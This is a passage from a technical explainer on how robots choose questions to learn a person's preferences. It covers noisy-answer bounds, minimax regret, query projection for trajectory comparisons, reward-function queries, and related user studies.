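People make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, but each mistake then loses less. At γ = 3, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0.99 errs 49% of the time and loses 0.005 on average. Between options worth 1 and 0, she errs 5% of the time and loses 0.047 on average. The average loss is larger, 0.089, for options worth 0.66 and 0.33.

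To find the worst gap, set the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives

(γz − 1) · e^(γz) = 1

Writing u for γz − 1 turns this into u·e^u = 1/e. The Lambert W function is defined as the solution of such equations: W(y) is the number u for which u·e^u = y. So u = W(1/e), which is about 0.279, and the worst gap is 1.279/γ. Since e^(γz) = 1/u at this point, the loss simplifies to u/γ:

largest loss for two options = W(1/e)/γ ≈ 0.279/γ

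At the gap in value where the expected loss from errors is largest, the person picks the worse of two options 22% of the time. Even this loss is small to her, because if two options differed in value by only that much, she would pick the worse one 43% of the time.

For k options, the largest loss is

Δ = W((k−1)/e)/γ

and it occurs when all the wrong options are tied. This is 0.463/γ for three options and about 1.10/γ for ten. The same bound holds when the robot is unsure of the reward, because the loss is then an average over candidates and each term is at most Δ.

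### The guarantee under logistic answers

Let OPT be the highest EUS of any set of k when answers are noiseless, and let η be the noiseless guarantee factor. The greedy set built for noiseless answers has a noiseless EUS of at least η · OPT, so under logistic answers its EUS is at least η · OPT − Δ. Its EPU is at least as high as its EUS.

Errors also cannot lift any question's EPU above OPT, because an error-free choice among k policies can always match a question with k answers, however unreliable those answers are. Dividing by OPT gives the guarantee:

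share of the best possible value ≥ η − Δ/OPT

Errors can still improve a poor question. Suppose the robot in the running example offers M together with a plan worth 0 under r1 and r2 and 11 under r3 and r4. A person who never errs always picks M, so the robot learns nothing. At γ = 1, she picks the other plan 27% of the time under r3 and r4 and almost never under r1 and r2. When she makes this error, the robot chooses policy B, so the question has an EVOI of about 1.1.

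The earlier example with five options and two features has a noiseless optimum of 0.674. For pairs, the guarantee at γ = 10 is 0.75 − 0.028/0.674, or about 0.71. At γ = 1 it drops to 0.75 − 0.279/0.674, or about 0.34.

The greedy pair in this example does much better than that as a share of total value. At γ = 1, Viappiani and Boutilier report an EPU of 0.555 for it, which is 97% of the best possible 0.570. But the best option without asking is already worth 0.55, so the greedy question adds 0.005, while the best question would add 0.020. At γ = 10, the greedy question loses little, adding 0.103 compared with 0.112 for the best question.

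The bound on the improvement carries over too. For pairs, the EVOI of the greedy question is at least half the best noiseless EVOI, minus Δ. With a best noiseless EVOI of 0.124, this guarantees an EVOI of at least 0.034 at γ = 10 and nothing at γ = 1.

### Experiments with simulated errors

Viappiani and Boutilier computed the actual loss for every pair of options in their datasets. These are the results for the rental listings and the houses.

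| Data | γ | Average loss | Largest loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals | 1 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.279 |
| Rentals | 10 | 0.0087 | 0.0238 | 0.0278 |
| Rentals | 30 | 0.0011 | 0.0074 | 0.0093 |
| Houses | 1 | 0.165 | 0.218 | 0.279 |
| Houses | 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0208 | 0.0278 |
| Houses | 30 | 0.0003 | 0.0061 | 0.0093 |

The average loss is about 60% of the bound when people make frequent errors, and a much smaller share of it when they answer accurately. This is because few pairs have a gap close to the worst-case gap, and people can easily tell the two options apart in most of the other pairs.

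They also simulated whole conversations. The system chose its questions as though answers were noiseless but updated its belief with the correct logistic model. They mention tests in which using the logistic model to choose questions as well brought no advantage, but don't report them in detail. On the rental data, with three options per question, greedy construction found the user's favourite after five questions at γ = 20 and about twelve at γ = 5. Query iteration, the local search that repeatedly replaces options, took eight questions at γ = 20 and ten at γ = 5 when it started from sampled reward functions.

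Greedy construction was less reliable on the housing data. With two options per question and γ = 20, every method except random questioning had a negligible loss after ten questions. At γ = 5, greedy construction usually found the best house, but in a few of the 20 runs it stalled on a worse one, and its average loss was still above zero after 30 questions. Query iteration did well on the same task. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the greedy guarantee may not be sufficient in practice.

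They don't explain the stalls. One possible cause is that a question that is useful when answers are error-free can become worthless when they aren't. In the five-option example, one pair's EVOI falls from 0.108 without errors to zero at γ = 1, because neither answer is then reliable enough to change the recommendation. A system that ignores errors when it chooses questions may keep asking questions like this one.

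Choosing questions carefully matters more when people answer with errors, according to simulations by Park and Collins (2026) in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They study robots, such as exoskeletons, that assist a person's movement and ask the person to compare two ways of being assisted. Noise increased the number of questions every method needed, but it also increased the relative advantage of chosen questions over random ones. In their standard setting, which includes noise, random questions took 958 comparisons to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, and their method took 413. Their method aims to reduce uncertainty about preferences, so these figures don't test the EUS.

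### When the error model is wrong

The robot computes all these guarantees from its own belief and its model of how people answer. If either is wrong, the percentages may be unrelated to what the person gets.

Suppose the robot asks {A, B} and assumes the answer is noiseless, but the person errs 45% of the time. The robot expects 20 but gets 11 on average, less than the 12 it would get without asking. A question is guaranteed not to lower the expected reward only if the robot's model is right. Overestimating the error rate is safer in this example. A robot that assumes a rate above 40% follows M after either answer, so it wastes a reliable answer but still gets 12.

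*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for robots that learn from demonstrations. Its grid-world experiments paired demonstrators at four skill levels, from random to optimal, with each of four assumed precisions. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's precision appeared better than overestimating it.

Overconfidence does more damage over a series of questions, because a robot that crosses off every candidate inconsistent with an answer can never restore one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that one false answer is then enough to exclude the true reward permanently. They cite an earlier finding that PEBBLE, a method for learning rewards from comparisons, performs 20% worse when 10% of the answers are wrong. To keep a few contradictions from eliminating a reward function,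 they collect answers in batches and assume that false answers make up no more than a certain share of each batch, which the designer has to choose.

The logistic model can also have the wrong form. For two options it is the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). It also assumes that people respond only to differences in total reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature of the options its own precision for each question, because a person may attend to some features and overlook others.

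Designers often set the precision by hand. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, choose a robot's questions by their EVOI and set the precision to suit the scale of the rewards and how accurate they think people are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the precision for each answer according to how reliable that answer is likely to be. Park and Collins treat the precision as unknown and infer it along with the reward.

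Greedy construction for noiseless answers has the advantage of not using the precision γ. A wrong value of γ therefore leaves the first question unchanged, but it distorts what the robot concludes from the answer and so affects which question it asks next. If the robot has a belief about γ, the bound on the loss still holds with 1/γ replaced by its average.

Most research on wrong models concerns questions chosen to maximise information. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, note that active learning uses its model both to choose the data and to interpret them. They show that prediction error depends partly on whether errors from limited data add to the model's built-in error or offset it. In their experiments, a criterion that accounts for this did better than the usual information criterion, which does not. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental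 Design* (2026) instead chooses the experiment that is most informative when the truth may differ from the model by a limited amount. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes the rule for updating beliefs, and reports results about as good as the standard method's when the model is right and usually better when it is wrong. None of this work provides a guarantee for greedy selection with EVOI.

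A higher guaranteed percentage is not necessarily safer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that a stricter assumption about human behaviour reduces the error that can be calculated but may increase the error that can't be. In the five-option example, the guarantee is 75% if answers are assumed to be noiseless and 71% if γ = 10 is assumed. If people do make mistakes, only the 71% guarantee is meaningful.

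### When the true reward is not on the list

Even a person who never errs can mislead a robot whose list of possible reward functions omits her true one. Suppose that under her true reward, A is worth 2, B 1, C 0 and M 12. Asked to choose between A and B, she correctly picks A. The robot concludes that the reward is r1 or r2, and nothing in her answer shows that both are wrong. It follows A and earns 2, although it expected 20.

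Park and Collins tested a version of this by hiding some of the features their simulated users cared about. Preference errors rose sharply, while adding irrelevant features did only modest harm. A reward model that was linear in the features never got below 10% error, because the users' true rewards were not linear. The mathematical family of the users mattered less. With a flexible reward model, the error after 1,000 questions was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four families, only one of which matched the method's assumptions.

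A greedy set offers some protection against an incomplete list of reward functions, because it always contains the policy that is best without asking, here M. If the person answers {M, C} without error and the robot follows her pick, she gets at least the value of M, even if her reward function isn't on the list. In the example above, she picks M and gets 12. This protection is lost if the robot replaces her pick with a new plan based on its belief, as it would after asking {A, M}. The pair {A, B}, the best question according to the robot's model, doesn't offer this protection.

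## When the worst case matters instead of the average

The EUS and the EPU are averages over the robot's belief, so they and their guarantees are only as good as the probabilities in that belief. A designer may not have reliable probabilities. Viappiani and Boutilier note that a prior is often hard to acquire and may not be available at all. Even if the belief is correct, an average can be the wrong measure when one bad outcome matters more than many good ones. For example, a plan that suits 99 people and ruins the hundredth can still have a high expected value.

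### Regret

The regret of a policy under a reward candidate is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that candidate. Under r1, M is worth 12 and the best policy, C, is worth 21, so M has a regret of 9. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. It requires a list of reward candidates but no probabilities for them.

If the person picks from a set S, she loses only the difference between the best policy of all and the best one in the set:

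regret(S) = max [ best(r) − m(S, r) ], with the maximum over the candidates r

Here best(r) is the highest value any policy has under r, and m(S, r) is again the highest value in S.

| Policy or pair | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| M | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| {M, C} | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
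| {A, M} | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any set, the EUS plus the average of the four regrets equals 20.5, the value of complete knowledge. Maximising the EUS is therefore the same as minimising the average regret. The worst-case approach differs only in that it minimises the maximum regret instead.

M has the smallest worst-case regret of the four policies, at 9. The robot could reduce this slightly by following C once in 21 times and M otherwise, which lowers its largest expected regret to 8.57. Randomising would not help if the robot averaged over a belief instead. The rest of the example ignores randomised policies.

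A simpler rule is to maximise the worst-case value, the lowest value a policy has under any candidate. Regan and Boutilier consider this too conservative, because it penalises a policy for low values that no policy could avoid. Suppose the robot adds a fifth candidate under which every policy is worth nothing. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, so the rule ranks them all equally, although their regrets do not change.

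In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random decision processes, minimax regret also led to policies much closer to the true optimum. In another test, which assigned computing resources to two servers, questions guided by minimax regret covered 12% of the state-action pairs, compared with just over 68% for questions guided by worst-case value.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each candidate is, so a single far-fetched one can determine the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier say its main limitation is that it cannot naturally handle mistaken answers.

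### How greedy selection loses its guarantee

A robot that builds its set greedily by regret starts with M, which has a regret of 9, and then adds C, which lowers the regret to 8. Adding a third option doesn't help, because A leaves a regret of 8 under r4 and B leaves 8 under r2. The best pair, {A, B}, has a regret of 1, and the best set of three, {A, B, C}, has a regret of 0. Greedy selection therefore doesn't guarantee a regret within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible.

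The cause is easier to see with worst-case value. M guarantees the person 12. Adding A alone gains nothing, because she still gets only 12 under r3 and r4, and adding B alone gains nothing for the same reason. Adding both raises the guarantee to 20. B's marginal gain rises from 0 to 8 once A is in the set, which violates submodularity. Taking the minimum over the candidates, unlike averaging over them, does not preserve diminishing returns.

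The loss from choosing greedily has no limit. If M were worth only 0.1 under every candidate, a greedy robot would still choose it first, because A, B and C each have a worst-case value of 0. No second policy would then raise the minimum, so the robot would guarantee only 0.1, while {A, B} guarantees 20. Krause, McMahan and colleagues give a similar example with four items and two objectives in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*. They study problems such as placing sensors when an adversary sees the placement and then chooses the objective on which it scores worst.

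They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive share of the best worst-case value, even a share that shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem. The coverage problem, in which each policy is worth either 1 or 0 under each candidate, shows why this applies to policy queries. If some k policies cover every candidate, the best worst-case value is 1, and any set that misses a candidate scores 0. An algorithm that guaranteed any positive share would therefore have to find a complete cover whenever one exists, which is NP-hard.

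This proof needs many objectives. For two objectives, *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2015) presents a different greedy-like algorithm with a guarantee close to the usual 1 − 1/e. A robot with only two reward candidates has little use for the algorithm, because it can show the best policy for each candidate and have no regret.

### Allowing a larger set

Krause and colleagues address this by letting the set grow. Their algorithm, Saturate, picks a target c and caps each objective's value at c. It then greedily adds the item that most increases the average of the capped values, until every objective reaches c. Greedy selection works well here because this average has diminishing returns. Saturate repeats the process with different targets, raising c when the resulting set is small enough and lowering it when the set is too large.

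With a target of 20 in the example, the robot again starts with M. The target caps C's value of 21 at 20, so A, B and C tie for the second pick with a gain of 4 each. If the robot takes A, it adds B next, and {M, A, B} guarantees 20. If it takes C, it needs all four policies. Either way, its list has the same worst-case value as the best pair but is longer. If limited to two policies, Saturate guarantees only 12.

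The algorithm can handle regret by giving each candidate its own target, equal to the best value under that candidate minus the regret the designer will accept.

If all values are whole numbers, Saturate matches the best set of k with at most

k · (1 + ln D)

items, where D is the largest total that any single item scores across the objectives. With thirty candidates and policies worth either 1 or 0, this formula allows up to eight policies to match the best pair. If a pair covers every candidate, five are in fact always enough, because one of its two policies covers at least half of the candidates still uncovered, and each greedy pick covers at least as many. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce this factor by any fixed percentage. The extra items may be affordable when they are sensors, but a person may have to compare five policies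 instead of two.

Saturate often needs fewer items than the bound allows. Krause and colleagues ran it with no extra items on rainfall data from 167 locations, aiming to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty at any location. Saturate did far better at this than greedy selection, and its average uncertainty was comparable to that of a greedy method designed to reduce the average. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008) is the journal version of this work.

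Allowing a larger set doesn't always help if adding an item can make an objective worse. *Structured Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee any positive share of the optimum, even with no limit on the size of the set. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into an objective, so that a set with a positive score on every objective would satisfy the formula. The same difficulty may arise for policy queries when people make mistakes, because an extra option can then lower the value of a set. But the theorem covers submodular functions in general, and the values of policy sets might be easier to optimize.

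### The best set is still the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier judge a question by the largest regret that any answer could leave the robot with, where the regret after an answer is the minimax regret over the candidates that remain. They prove that a set of k policies with the lowest regret as a set to choose from is still a best question of that size, and that its regret is the same by both measures.

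The proof is the same as for the EUS and the EPU, with regrets in place of values. Asking a set as a question leaves at most the regret of that set. The replacement step now uses the minimax regret policy for each answer. It turns any question into a set whose regret is no higher than the regret left by the question. No question can therefore leave less regret than the best set has, because the step would then produce a set better than the best one.

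In the example, both measures are 1 for {A, B}. {A, M} is again as good a question as {A, B} but a worse set. Its regret as a set is 9, but if she picks M, the robot switches to B, and the regret left is 1. The greedy question {M, C} was worth 4.5 of a possible 8 points by EVOI, more than half the best improvement. But it reduces the worst-case regret by only 1 point, from 9 to 8, while {A, B} reduces it by 8.

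### Adding the option the worst case favours

Viappiani and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program to find the best set exactly. They first solve it for the best set against a few reward functions, then look for the reward function under which that set has the most regret. If this regret is higher than the set's highest regret under the functions already included, they add the new function and solve again.

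A faster heuristic, the setwise chain of adversaries, starts with the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. At each later step, it finds the reward function under which the current set does worst and adds the best option for that function. In the running example, M does worst under r1 and r3, so the heuristic adds C and ends with the same pair as greedy selection.

It also misses the best pair in Viappiani and Boutilier's five-option example, where the customer's weighting of two features is unknown. It starts with a compromise that is not the customer's favourite under any weighting, and ends with a pair whose regret is 0.45, compared with 0.07 for the best pair. The pair does much better as a question, leaving a regret of only 0.1. One round of query iteration, using the regret version of the replacement step, turns the heuristic's pair into the best one.

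These are their average times for building one set, in seconds. In the configuration problems, products have 15 yes-or-no attributes, and 30 random constraints leave more than 5,000 possible products on average.

| Problem | k | Heuristic | Query iteration | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 synthetic items | 2 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 19.47 |
| 187 rentals | 2 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 37.52 |
| 506 houses | 2 | 0.72 | 2.81 | 277.33 |
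| Configuration | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Configuration | 3 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 39.07 |
| Configuration | 5 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 742.07 |

For configuration problems with five options, the heuristic is about 3,700 times faster than the exact method. On the rental data with three options per question, it reduced the minimax regret to zero after about 35 questions, compared with 50 for showing the three rentals with the smallest individual regrets. The system was already recommending the user's favourite after about 25 questions, but it needed another ten to prove that no other rental was better. In configuration problems with pairs, the exact method did better for the first 30 questions, after which the heuristic overtook it.

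Each step of the heuristic after the first requires only the best policy for one reward candidate. This makes it easy for a robot to use, but it also means the heuristic can never add a compromise. In the earlier example, there are four specialist policies, each worth 20 under one candidate, and two compromises, each worth 15 under two candidates. The two compromises together have a regret of 5. The heuristic's second policy is always a specialist, so its pair leaves one candidate uncovered and has a regret of 20.

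With ten candidates, the robot can avoid the heuristic. It can compute the minimax regret policy for each of the 1,023 groups of candidates and then compare the 511 ways to divide the candidates into two groups. If the robot may randomise, it can find each of these policies by solving a linear program.

For a continuous region of reward functions, computing minimax regret is NP-hard even for a single policy. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, speed it up with a stock of policies prepared in advance. They build the stock by the same step as the heuristic, finding the reward function under which the stock falls furthest short of the optimum and adding the best policy for it. In their tests, this shortfall, which is the regret of the stock as a set, fell to less than 1% of its initial value after 500 policies. Unlike a question, which has to stay short,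 a stock can keep growing until its regret is negligible.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) uses minimax regret for questions about safety. For example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows that it is allowed to change some features, such as its own position, but it doesn't know whether the person minds a dirty carpet or a moved box. It leaves the features it is unsure about unchanged unless she gives permission, and it may ask her once about k of them.

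Zhang and colleagues compare each question about k features with other questions of the same size rather than with complete knowledge. A question's regret is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another, whatever the person's true permissions are. The number of possible questions grows quickly, so their algorithm reduces the search in three ways.

- It drops features that the robot would never want to change. The algorithm first plans as though everything were allowed, then forbids the changes this plan makes and plans again, until no new features appear. In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and a door. The algorithm has to plan for only 5 of the 16 subsets of these features, because the plans it has already found settle the other 11.
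- It considers only a growing pool of features. For each question, it finds the rival plan that causes the most regret and adds the features this plan changes to the pool. Once no rival plan brings in a new feature, the pool is certain to contain a best question.
- It skips questions that cannot beat one it has already evaluated. Take the rival plan that causes the most regret for an earlier question. If a new question covers none of that plan's features beyond those the earlier question covered, its regret is at least as high.

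In some layouts, a pool of three carpets is enough to find the best question about two, however many carpets there are. In others, the pool grows to include every relevant feature, and the algorithm may have to evaluate every pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a question as good as the one from exhaustive search, and its running time grew much more slowly as k increased. They report times for exhaustive search only up to k = 3.

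They also adapted the chain of adversaries heuristic to this problem. According to *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, the heuristic is faster than their algorithm but doesn't always find the best question. It nearly matched their algorithm for small k and fell behind as k grew, until k approached the number of unknown features and every method did well. In their plots by number of relevant features, the gap was largest for questions about four features when all ten were relevant.

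The heuristic makes mistakes because it plans for the best case. In a variant where the robot may ask whether it can leave a door open or whether it can open the door and then close it, the heuristic selects both questions about the same door. The minimax regret method selects one question about the door and one about the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step and permission to cross the carpet is worth more.

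If the robot already has a safe plan, a poor question does little harm. At worst, the robot learns nothing useful and follows that plan, because it never changes a feature without permission.

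## Turning policy queries into questions a person can answer

The guarantee for greedy construction applies to questions about whole policies and assumes the person picks the best policy offered. On the rock-collection grid, a policy gives an action for each of 150 cells. To compare two policies, a person would have to imagine how the robot moves from every cell it might reach, including after random slips. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that policies take effort to communicate and are hard to understand.

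People find it easier to compare trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions, than policies. In a trajectory query, the person sees k trajectories of equal length that begin in the same state and picks one.

### Why greedy construction fails for trajectories

A trajectory ends after a few steps, so it doesn't specify what the robot should do afterwards or in cells the trajectory never reaches. The robot can't simply follow whatever the person picks, so the EUS isn't defined for a set of trajectories. The proof that a set with the highest EUS is a best question also fails, because it requires showing the person whole plans.

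Zhang and colleagues assume that a person picks the trajectory most similar to what she would do herself. They measure similarity by adding up the distances between the two paths at each step. Adding up the rewards along each trajectory instead would not work, since a person may like a path that collects nothing in its four steps but leads towards a valuable rock.

The robot could still build a trajectory query greedily by its EPU, but it can end up with a worthless question when a valuable one was available. Suppose the person would steer either slightly left or slightly right of centre, and the robot can show a far-left path, a middle path or a far-right path. A single path carries no information, so all three tie as the first choice. If the robot starts with the middle path, she will pick it over either of the others, so adding a second path reveals nothing. Asking her to choose between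 the two outer paths would have revealed which way she steers.

### Query projection

Cohn proposes a way around this, which Zhang and colleagues apply to trajectories. The robot first builds a target, the policy query it would ask if it could. It then chooses, from the questions it can ask, the one whose answer leaves the least uncertainty about how the person would answer the target. Cohn calls this step query projection.

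In one of his examples, an agent recommends a home to a buyer. The agent knows that she has a limited budget but not whether she wants to live in a gated community. The two best homes for her differ only in whether they are gated, but neither is available to show. The agent can instead show her two homes that are too expensive, one gated and one not. It would never recommend either, but her choice between them settles which of the two best homes she would prefer.

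For a target q* and an askable question q, the remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy

H(q*|q) = − Σ P(j) · [ Σ P(π|j) · log₂ P(π|j) ]

where the outer sum runs over the answers j to q, and the inner sum over the policies π in q*. P(π|j) is the probability that the person would have picked π from the target, given that she answered j. The robot chooses the question with the lowest H(q*|q).

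Suppose the target in the running example is the best pair, {A, B}. The person would pick A under r1 and r2 and B under r3 and r4, so the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty about her pick. The table compares four possible trajectory queries, each with two trajectories, and also includes the greedy pair, {M, C}, as an alternative target.

| Candidates under which she picks the first trajectory | Bits left about {A, B} | Bits left about {M, C} | EVOI |
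|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| r1, r3 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| r1, r4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.69 for the third query, with {A, B} as the target, is the average uncertainty left after her answer. She picks the first trajectory with probability 3/4. The robot then gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. If she picks the second trajectory, her reward function must be r4, so she would certainly have picked B, which leaves 0 bits. The average is 3/4 · 0.92 = 0.69 bits.

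If the robot can ask the query in the top row, projecting {A, B} finds it with no loss. If it can't, projection selects the query worth 3.5 over the one worth 4.5. If only the queries worth 4.5 and 0 are available, they tie at one bit each, so the robot may ask the one worth 0.

A poor target causes a different problem. If the robot projects the greedy pair {M, C}, it chooses the query worth 4.5 even when it could ask the one worth 8.

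Projection brings entropy back as a criterion, but only to measure uncertainty about the answer to the target, which the robot chose to further its aim of a better plan. Projection also saves computation, because once the robot has found the target and worked out what the person would do under each reward candidate, it can score any number of trajectory queries without planning again.

### What can still be proved

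No percentage guarantee survives projection, since the chosen question can be worth nothing when another is worth 4.5. Cohn does prove a limit on the loss in points. It requires a target that query iteration would leave unchanged, so that the policy the person picks is also the robot's best plan given her pick. Then

EVOI(target) − EVOI(q) ≤ (1 − e^(−H)) · (highest value − lowest value)

where H is the conditional entropy in natural units, or 0.693 times the number of bits. This holds because low entropy means the robot can usually guess her pick from the target. It follows the policy it guesses, and a wrong guess costs at most the full range of values.

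In the running example, the range is 21 points. For the query that leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about {A, B}, the bound on the loss is just under 8 points. The target is worth 8 points, so the bound guarantees almost no value for the query, which is actually worth 3.5. For a query that leaves a full bit of uncertainty, the bound is 10.5 points, more than the target is worth.

Cohn's bound also covers greedy targets, provided the robot first improves the greedy set by query iteration until the set stops changing. The bound then allows a further loss of 1/e, or about 37%, of the range. (Cohn's text gives 0.37%, which appears to be an error.) But the theorem doesn't cover the greedy version in his experiments or the method used by Zhang and colleagues, because both project the greedy set without query iteration.

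### Choosing the start and the trajectories

A trajectory query needs a starting state and k paths from it, and there are far too many combinations to score. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate trajectories from the target. For each policy in the target, the robot lists the reward candidates under which that policy beats the others. It draws one candidate from each list, finds the best policy for that candidate, and follows it for a few steps from the proposed starting state.

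They don't show the start of the target policies, because a policy like M, which is optimal for the average of several reward functions, may not resemble anything a person with any one of those functions would do.

The robot repeats the draw 20 times for each state and averages the conditional entropy of the resulting queries. It should then start from the state with the lowest average. The paper describes choosing the highest, which contradicts its projection rule and is probably a wording mistake.

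This procedure can produce a bad query even from a good target. With {A, B} as the target, the robot draws r1 or r2 for A and r3 or r4 for B. C is the best policy under both r1 and r3, so one draw in four compares C with itself. The robot scores a state by its average, so the query it finally asks may be a bad one. Keeping the best of the sampled queries would reduce this risk.

### Tests with rocks and cars

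Zhang and colleagues tested projection on the rock-collection grid with trajectories of four steps. They used two or four options with five reward candidates, and two or eight with ten, and ran 40 trials for each data point. The simulated person never made a mistake, and the robot had an exact model of how she chose.

They compared projection with random questions and with two heuristics by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Expected belief change starts from the state where the answer is likely to shift the robot's probabilities most. Query by disagreement starts from the state where the best policies for different reward candidates produce paths that are furthest apart. Both heuristics draw their candidates according to the belief, regardless of which differences matter to the plan.

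With two options, projection gave a higher EVOI than the alternatives for both five and ten candidates. The difference was larger when the stakes were unequal, especially when one candidate's rocks were worth far more than the others', because the target already singles out that candidate.

The advantage shrank as the number of options approached the number of candidates. With eight options and ten candidates, almost any reasonable question is very informative, so careful selection matters less. All the trajectory queries also fell further behind the greedy policy query, because it is hard to find eight equally informative paths from a single state. Projection took slightly longer than building the policy query alone, and the two heuristics were faster than either.

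The driving test, with its five types of driver, gave similar results. With two options, projection did as well as the greedy policy query. Expected belief change did worse, but caught up when the query offered more options. The researchers could not compute the best policy query for this test, so it doesn't show how close either method came to the optimum.

They also report, without giving figures, that projection still worked best when the robot could ask a few questions. With more questions, the other approaches can match or beat it. Expected belief change tends to rule out about half the remaining candidates with each question, which works well when there are enough questions to identify the true one.

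### When the target is out of reach

Cohn's experiments show more clearly when projection fails. His agent recommends one of 15 houses from the Boston dataset but can only ask the buyer to compare two houses from another list. Each experiment has 300 trials.

When he drew both lists at random, projection came closer to an exhaustive search of the askable questions than any other approximate method did. The targets had an average EVOI of 0.9, well above that of the best askable questions, so projection did not need a near-perfect match to work well. Its lead over a method that reduces uncertainty about which house is best widened when he drew the askable houses from the 15 that the agent could recommend.

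Cohn then designed a case to make projection fail. He added two risky houses whose value depended on only two features. Each was a bad choice on average but excellent for some buyers, so the target query was always about this pair. He also shrank those two features in the askable houses, which made it hard to learn how much the buyer cared about them. When he shrank them to less than 30% of their original size, projection did worse than the method that reduces uncertainty about the best house. When he removed them entirely, projection did no better than random questions. Shrinking them without adding the risky houses made little difference.

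The agent kept trying to find out which risky house was better, although no available question could give it enough information to recommend either. Exhaustive search often chose lopsided questions, with one unlikely answer that would justify recommending a risky house. Projection chose balanced questions that reduced the entropy more but often left the recommendation unchanged.

Unequal stakes therefore help projection only if the askable questions can reveal the high-stakes difference. On the grid, a four-step path could often reveal it, but the houses in Cohn's trap could not. Replacing the exact target with a greedy one made almost no difference in any of his four experiments, so the weakness was in the projection step.

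### Asking about reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues instead have the person choose among proposed reward functions. Their method builds on inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants rather than as a complete description of it.

In their example, Alice is designing an agent that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks a $7 non-stop daytime flight, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both are worse than the $7 flight, but when she chooses the second, the program learns that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight, which it could not learn from her first choice.

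The program picks the first reward function at random and then repeatedly adds the one that makes the answer most informative. Mindermann and colleagues claim no guarantee for this greedy method. The usual theorem doesn't apply because, as with the EPU, a query with only one option provides no information.

They tested the method on choosing flights and on navigating a 10-by-10 grid. Each run had 20 questions, answered by a simulated designer who sometimes made mistakes. After each question, they measured how much value the agent lost in new environments. Greedily chosen questions did much better than random ones and than the original method, in which the designer picks once from the full set of reward functions. In a separate test, even small questions chosen at random overtook the original method after as few as five answers.

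If Alice judges each reward function by the behaviour it produces, as intended, she is answering a policy query in another form. In the running example, the robot could present {A, B} as a choice between the mean of r1 and r2 and the mean of r3 and r4, because A and B are the best policies for those two means. At least one best policy query can always be presented this way. A robot that chose its reward functions by EUS could therefore keep the greedy guarantee, but Alice would still have to compare whole policies.

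To make the task easier, Mindermann and colleagues also designed feature queries. The program fixes most of the weights in the reward function, and Alice sets the remaining one, two or three, perhaps with sliders that show the effect on the agent's behaviour. A single question can cover hundreds of reward functions without listing them. These questions worked well even with one adjustable weight. But the researchers didn't test any of their questions on people. They also assumed that people answer larger questions as accurately as smaller ones, which they call unrealistic.

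### What real people can answer

Recent user studies used other methods to choose questions, so they don't test projection or the greedy guarantee. They do show which features make a question easier to answer.

The options have to look different. *DAPPER* (2025) showed people pairs of robot behaviours and let them say that they couldn't tell which was better, which they did for about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference passed a threshold. The logistic answer model, by contrast, predicts almost random choices between nearly equal options. Offering a "can't tell" answer may therefore prevent some of the errors that the model predicts.

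Short lists also seem sensible. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) used three trajectories per question to stay within the limits of working memory. After a pilot study, the researchers added a box for saving one trajectory, because participants wanted to refer back to earlier ones. Short lists also suit projection, which had its clearest advantage with two options.

The choice of question also affects how hard it is for people to answer. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six questions per task, each asking them to compare two trajectories. They found the questions from the paper's method easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those from the alternatives.

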